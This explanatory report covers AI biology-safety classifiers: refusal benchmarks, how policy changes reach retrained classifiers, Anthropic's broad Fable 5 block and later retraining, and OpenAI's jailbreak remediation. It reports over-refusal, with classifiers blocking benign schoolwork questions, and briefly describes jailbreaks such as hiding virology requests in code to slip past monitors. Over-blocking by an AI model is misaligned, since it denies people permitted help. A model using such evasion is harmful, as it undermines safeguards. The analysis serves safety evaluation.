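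Kimi K2.6's results are harder to explain. It refused fewer than 30% of BioTIER's restricted prompts but 94.6% of all RefusalBench prompts, including nearly all of the benign ones. Differences in the tests' subject matter and filters at the hosting services the two teams used may explain some of this gap. Neither figure is a reliable guide to the model itself until someone runs both tests through the same service.

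The testers also have their own interests. Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, a co-author of *BioSecBench-Refusal*, says in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* that his "daily experience" with frontier AI "is one of frustration". LatchBio's customers benefit if models refuse less research. According to its *Latch Biosecurity* page, LatchBio also offers AI developers benchmarks, audits and red-teaming, which are easier to sell if existing safeguards look weak. SecureBio assesses models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, for developers before release. These interests don't make the results wrong, but outside researchers cannot easily check the results because only approved users can get the full *BioSecBench-Refusal* tasks and the BioTIER prompts. Weidener and colleagues have published their 141 main prompts but withheld the 15 openly harmful ones.

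All three benchmark papers predate GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's August 2026 revision of the biology classifier on Fable 5. The changes Marshall and colleagues recorded between May and July suggest that these results can go out of date within weeks, even when a model's name stays the same. SecureBio therefore keeps a public tracker of refusal rates and plans to update it as developers release new models.

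## How a policy revision reaches a retrained classifier

A trained classifier keeps applying an old rule until its developer retrains it on revised data. A reasoning monitor that reads the policy can apply new wording at once, though the developer still has to test the result. Developers loosen their policies when users complain about wrongful blocks, and tighten them when a model becomes more capable or someone finds a gap.

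### From a changed rule to a new classifier

A complete revision has seven steps:

1. Change the rule. The policy's authors rewrite the text and name the nearby requests that should keep their old category.
2. Find the examples whose labels the change alters. This is quick if the developer recorded which rule produced each example, and slow if it kept only the labels.
3. Relabel those examples or generate new ones.
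4. Retrain the classifier.
5. Choose the threshold again, because a score of 0.5 from the new classifier may not mean the same as 0.5 from the old one.
6. Test whether the new classifier misses restricted content that the old one caught.
7. Release it, ideally after a period in which it runs beside the old one without blocking anything.

Relabelling is enough when the existing texts cover the cases the new rule distinguishes and only their labels need to change. A more detailed rule usually requires new texts as well. A developer that blocks a whole topic has little reason to generate examples on both sides of a boundary within it, so when it later draws one, it may have few examples nearby.

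### One rule among twenty

Suppose a developer's constitution has ten rules that restrict topics and ten that permit them, and its input classifier was trained on 1,000 requests for each rule. One restricting rule covers every question about how companies make vaccines. After students complain, the developer decides to allow general questions on the subject. Another rule still restricts detailed help with growing viruses.

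The engineers start with the 1,000 requests generated from the vaccine rule. Of these, 900 are general questions that should now be labelled "allowed". The other 100 ask for detailed help with growing viruses, so they stay restricted under the other rule. The engineers then search the remaining 19,000 requests and find 40 more general vaccine questions, which a language model had written for a rule on influenza research. Switching every label under the vaccine rule to "allowed" would have mislabelled the 100 requests about growing viruses and missed the 40 written for the influenza rule.

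The engineers also generate 600 new general questions about vaccines, all labelled "allowed". The effect of any old labels they leave in place can be estimated if the classifier cannot tell the old questions from the new ones. Training then pushes it to give all of them the same score, p. If a share q of the questions carry the label "restricted", the average penalty per question is

−q · log p − (1 − q) · log(1 − p)

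The loss is lowest when p = q, so the score settles near the share of restricted labels. The table applies this to the vaccine questions, excluding the 40 strays.

| What the engineers do | Labelled restricted | Labelled allowed | Score | At threshold 0.3 | At threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change only the rule's text | 900 | 0 | 1.00 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Add the 600 new questions | 900 | 600 | 0.60 | Blocked | Blocked |
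| Also relabel 300 old questions | 600 | 900 | 0.40 | Blocked | Allowed |
| Relabel all 900 | 0 | 1,500 | 0.00 | Allowed | Allowed |

In the second row, the developer has changed the policy, written 600 correct examples and retrained the classifier, but it still blocks general questions about vaccines. In the third row, the result depends on the threshold. Real scores would also vary around 0.40, so two students who worded the same question differently might get different results.

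Sometimes a classifier can tell old examples from new ones. If a newer language model wrote the 600 questions, they may differ in style from the other 900, and the classifier may learn to allow the newer style and block the older one. It would then do well on test questions from the newer model but keep blocking users who write like the older model.

Old labels in the test set cause a different problem. Suppose the test set has 100 requests for each of the ten restricting rules, and the revision allows 90 of the 100 vaccine requests. A classifier that follows the new policy perfectly will let those 90 through. If nobody has relabelled them, they will count as misses, and measured recall will be 91% instead of 100%. An engineer who lowers the threshold to recover the nine points will block the vaccine requests again and probably block other harmless requests too.

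### Testing for lost detection

Allowing a topic can also lower the classifier's scores for restricted requests that resemble it. To check for this, the developer runs the old and new classifiers on the same restricted requests and counts the requests they classify differently.

In the example, 910 test requests are still restricted. Suppose both classifiers catch 850 of them, only the old one catches 25, only the new one catches 10, and both miss 25. Overall recall has fallen only slightly, from 875 in 910 (96.2%) to 860 in 910 (94.5%), but most of the newly missed requests may fall under one rule. The rule on growing viruses now has 110 requests in the test, including the 10 that moved from the vaccine rule. If 20 of the 25 newly missed requests are among them, recall on that rule has dropped by about 18 percentage points, unless the new classifier also made gains there. The developer should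 therefore compare results rule by rule, starting with the rules closest to the change.

A small test leaves some doubt even when the classifier misses nothing. If it misses none of n randomly chosen restricted requests, its true miss rate is probably below 3/n, the usual 95% confidence limit. If a rule is tested with 100 such requests, the classifier could still be missing up to about 3% of the requests that rule restricts. Ruling out a miss rate above 0.3% takes about 1,000 requests.

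### Why Fable 5 launched with a broad block

Anthropic revised its rules to make them stricter when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. Its earlier classifiers had blocked a narrow selection of queries related to biological weapons. Anthropic said at the launch that it doubted this was still enough, because its models had become better at real scientific tasks and it was concerned that well-resourced malicious actors might seek help with highly risky research.

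Anthropic illustrated the second reason with a test on adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use to deliver genes. The models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic had not trained its models for this task, but its most capable ones outperformed specialised protein models. Anthropic acknowledges that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting. The result is therefore evidence that the models are skilled at one useful step, but little evidence that they could design a dangerous virus.

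Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic later estimated that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. It reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback to the older model. That figure covers all subjects, so nearly every biology session could still have involved one.

Biologists objected quickly. In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post published by Cremieux, an anonymous biologist complained that the safeguards blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. The biologist also argued that Anthropic was making strong claims about biological risk without publicly showing much competence in biology, and that this could lead governments to overregulate useful research. These objections concerned the threat model as well as the classifier's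 accuracy. Better training data could stop the classifier from blocking coursework questions, but it would not settle whether the risk justified restricting professional research.

An informal, unreviewed test gives some idea of how broad the block was. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes how Fable 5 responded to 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the general knowledge test, with 15 questions from each of eight subjects. The safeguards blocked 43:

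- all 15 in high-school biology;
- 11 in virology;
- 9 in college chemistry;
- 8 in college medicine;
- none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security.

Opus 4.8 answered all 120. One of the blocked questions concerned natural selection in giraffes.

Fifteen questions per subject are too few to establish that the classifier treated school biology more strictly than virology. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten. But the results fit Anthropic's description of a block on almost all biology. Whether these blocks count as false positives depends on the policy, because Anthropic had chosen to block such questions for the time being even though it considered them harmless.

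The test ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where a block appeared as an error message about a possible policy violation. Such an error can stop a longer automated job, which may explain some of the complaints about sessions ending mid-task.

### The August retraining

Anthropic published the revision on August 7, about two months after the launch. It had suspended access to Fable 5 for part of that time, after the US government issued an export control directive. Anthropic spent several weeks on the new constitution, expert comments, new training data, retraining and a final check.

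Anthropic expected users to see far fewer fallbacks when they asked about laboratory results, symptoms or school biology, and healthcare professionals to get more help with clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked for the general public, and professionals could get access through a vetted programme. By then, blocked requests went to Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8, which had handled them before.

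This account covers most of the seven steps, but the missing ones affect how to interpret the result. Anthropic does not say how many old examples it relabelled or replaced, or whether it changed the threshold. A lower fallback rate could come from better examples, a higher threshold or both. Anthropic says the classifier became better at telling benign queries from dual-use ones, which suggests that better examples lowered the rate, but it published no comparison of the old and retrained classifiers at the same false positive rate.

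### What the 85% measures

The reported drop of about 85% covers all biology-related fallbacks, without separating false positives from correct blocks. The table uses invented figures, starting with 1,000 fallbacks under the launch classifier, of which 900 are on harmless requests and 100 are on requests that should stay blocked. In each row, the total falls to 150.

| Harmless requests still blocked | Restricted requests still blocked | Fall in false positives | Restricted requests newly let through |
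|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 94% | 0 |
| 90 | 60 | 90% | 40 |
| 150 | 0 | 83% | 100 |

Anthropic checked that the classifier still generally triggers on restricted content, which makes the last row very unlikely. But "generally" could describe either of the other rows, and the announcement gives no rate of missed harmful content. Anthropic's launch announcement included test results for how well its cybersecurity classifiers resisted attack, but gave none for biology.

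If Anthropic ran both classifiers on the same requests and the new one still caught every restricted request the old one did, the 85% figure implies that requests that should stay blocked made up at most 15% of the original fallbacks. This is plausible, because far more people ask about symptoms and schoolwork than about virology research. If the share was higher, the new classifier must be letting some restricted requests through.

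The figure also covers several products, which may have changed by different amounts. If a chat service produced 900 of the original fallbacks and a programming tool produced 100, a 90% fall for the chat service and a 40% fall for the programming tool would leave 90 and 60, again a total of 150. Someone who used only the programming tool would see much less improvement than the overall 85%.

Not every block produces a fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's own apps sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8, while the API refused them unless the customer had enabled a fallback. A count of fallbacks could therefore omit many blocked API requests, depending on how the developer records them.

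### Later changes to the same safeguards

When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it described the August result as an 85% drop in how often the safeguards fired on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. In August, the figure had referred to all biology-related fallbacks. Both descriptions can be true if nearly all the fallbacks at launch came from elementary requests. But if only 80% did, and everything else stayed blocked, an 85% drop among these requests would have reduced the total by only 68%. The September figure is closer to a false positive rate, though it covers only the easiest part of the subject.

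In the same release, Anthropic said its new cybersecurity safeguards blocked 60% fewer false positives, partly because it now allowed Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities. This policy change complicates the comparison because a request that was correctly blocked under the old policy can be a false positive under the new one, even if the classifier gives it the same score.

To separate the effect of the policy change from the effect of fixing the classifier's mistakes, a developer can label one fixed set of conversations under both the old and new policies, then run both classifiers on it. For example, the old classifier might block 200 conversations that the new policy allows, while the new classifier blocks only 50 of them. If the old policy restricted 120 of the 150 conversations that are no longer blocked, the policy change accounts for those 120. The old policy already allowed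 the other 30, so the old classifier had blocked them by mistake.

Anthropic reduced biology blocks again in November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), early testing across Anthropic's Claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork showed about 40% fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 had used the August safeguards. If Anthropic measured both reductions in the same way, the combined reduction since launch would be about 91% (0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09 of the original blocks). This estimate is rough because the two tests involved different models and may have covered different products and users.

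Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, but Help Net Security reports no measurements to support this. The article also doesn't report whether Anthropic changed the biology rules again or improved the classifier under the same rules.

A dated record of policy changes would make such comparisons easier. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026) contains a change log, but its June 25 entries correct the document itself, including a description of alignment risk, a broken link and an account of a benchmark. A useful log for a biology policy would give the old and new rules, the date each product adopted the change, and the results of the old and new classifiers on the same test. A developer could withhold wording that might help attackers and still publish overall rates of missed content and false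 positives.

### OpenAI's rapid remediation process

OpenAI's published process for ChatGPT agent deals with the opposite problem, restricted content that gets through. Its rapid remediation protocol covers universal jailbreaks (single strategies that work on many different requests) and other vulnerabilities. OpenAI finds them by monitoring social media and other outside sources, looking for jailbreaks in biology-related traffic, and running a bug bounty, which invites outsiders to report weaknesses. OpenAI selects researchers for the bounty, and they try to complete a series of steps with one jailbreak strategy.

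A dedicated team assesses each report and fixes the vulnerability. The team may reproduce the jailbreak and confirm that the company's systems missed it. It can then patch the automated systems, update the policy and safety evaluations, or determine that a model needs retraining. It also examines all detected vulnerabilities in routine safety reviews after deployment.

The right repair depends on the cause. If the policy restricts the content but the monitor missed it, engineers can repair the monitor or give it better training examples. If the policy does not cover the content, the monitor may have applied its rules correctly. Someone then has to write a new rule first, because more training on the old labels will not help. If the main model gave an answer it should have refused, the monitor can block similar answers while OpenAI prepares to retrain the model.

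A patch to the monitor alone may not last. When the developer next generates training data from the policy, the new data will lack the fix unless someone has added it to the policy. The evaluations also need to include the newly discovered attack, because otherwise they can't show whether a later classifier has become vulnerable to it again. OpenAI's process, as described, addresses both problems because it covers the policy and the evaluations.

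A quick patch can also create new false positives. Suppose attackers hide virology requests inside computer code, and engineers add 200 such requests to the training data as restricted examples. Without harmless requests in the same format, the classifier may learn to block biology students writing ordinary programs. The channels OpenAI lists are meant to find missed content, so they may not alert the remediation team to this kind of mistake. The developer needs to run its usual tests on harmless requests before releasing the patch, or soon afterwards if the danger is urgent.

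### Keeping several safeguards on one policy

Because OpenAI based its model training, monitors and account review on one taxonomy, a revision has to reach all three. If one of them stays on the old policy, the consequences depend on whether the revision allows or restricts a topic.

| Safeguard still on the old policy | If the revision allows a topic | If the revision restricts a topic |
|---|---|---|
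| Model training | The model keeps refusing, even though the monitor would pass its answers | The model keeps answering, and the monitor has to catch every answer |
| Monitors | The monitor blocks answers that the model now gives correctly | The monitor passes any restricted answer the model gives by mistake |
| Account review | Reviewers may investigate people for permitted questions | Reviewers may overlook repeated attempts to get restricted help |

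These safeguards change at different speeds. A developer can quickly edit the policy in a reasoning monitor, but Anthropic took several weeks to retrain a classifier, including the work on its constitution. Changes to the main model may have to wait for the next round of training. When a policy adds a restriction, it makes sense to update the monitor first, because the monitor can block answers that the model has not yet learned to refuse. When a policy adds a permission, the developer should brief account reviewers before opening access, so that they do not ban someone for something the policy now allows.

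Reviewers also have to deal with evidence from before the revision. An account may have ten flags for questions about vaccine manufacturing that the new policy permits. If the review system only adds up flags, the old ones will still count against that user. Recording the policy version with each flag lets the developer reassess the flag later. The same record helps when a topic becomes restricted, because reviewers can see that a user asked about it while it was allowed.

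A retrained classifier protects only the systems that run it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were off during 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic disclosed this in a risk report and downgraded its verdict from February. The total includes all the exchanges, not just those, if any, that involved dangerous biology. But better rules or examples could not have helped where the classifiers were off. Before treating a revision as complete, a developer therefore needs to check which classifier version, if any, is running in each public product, API and internal system.
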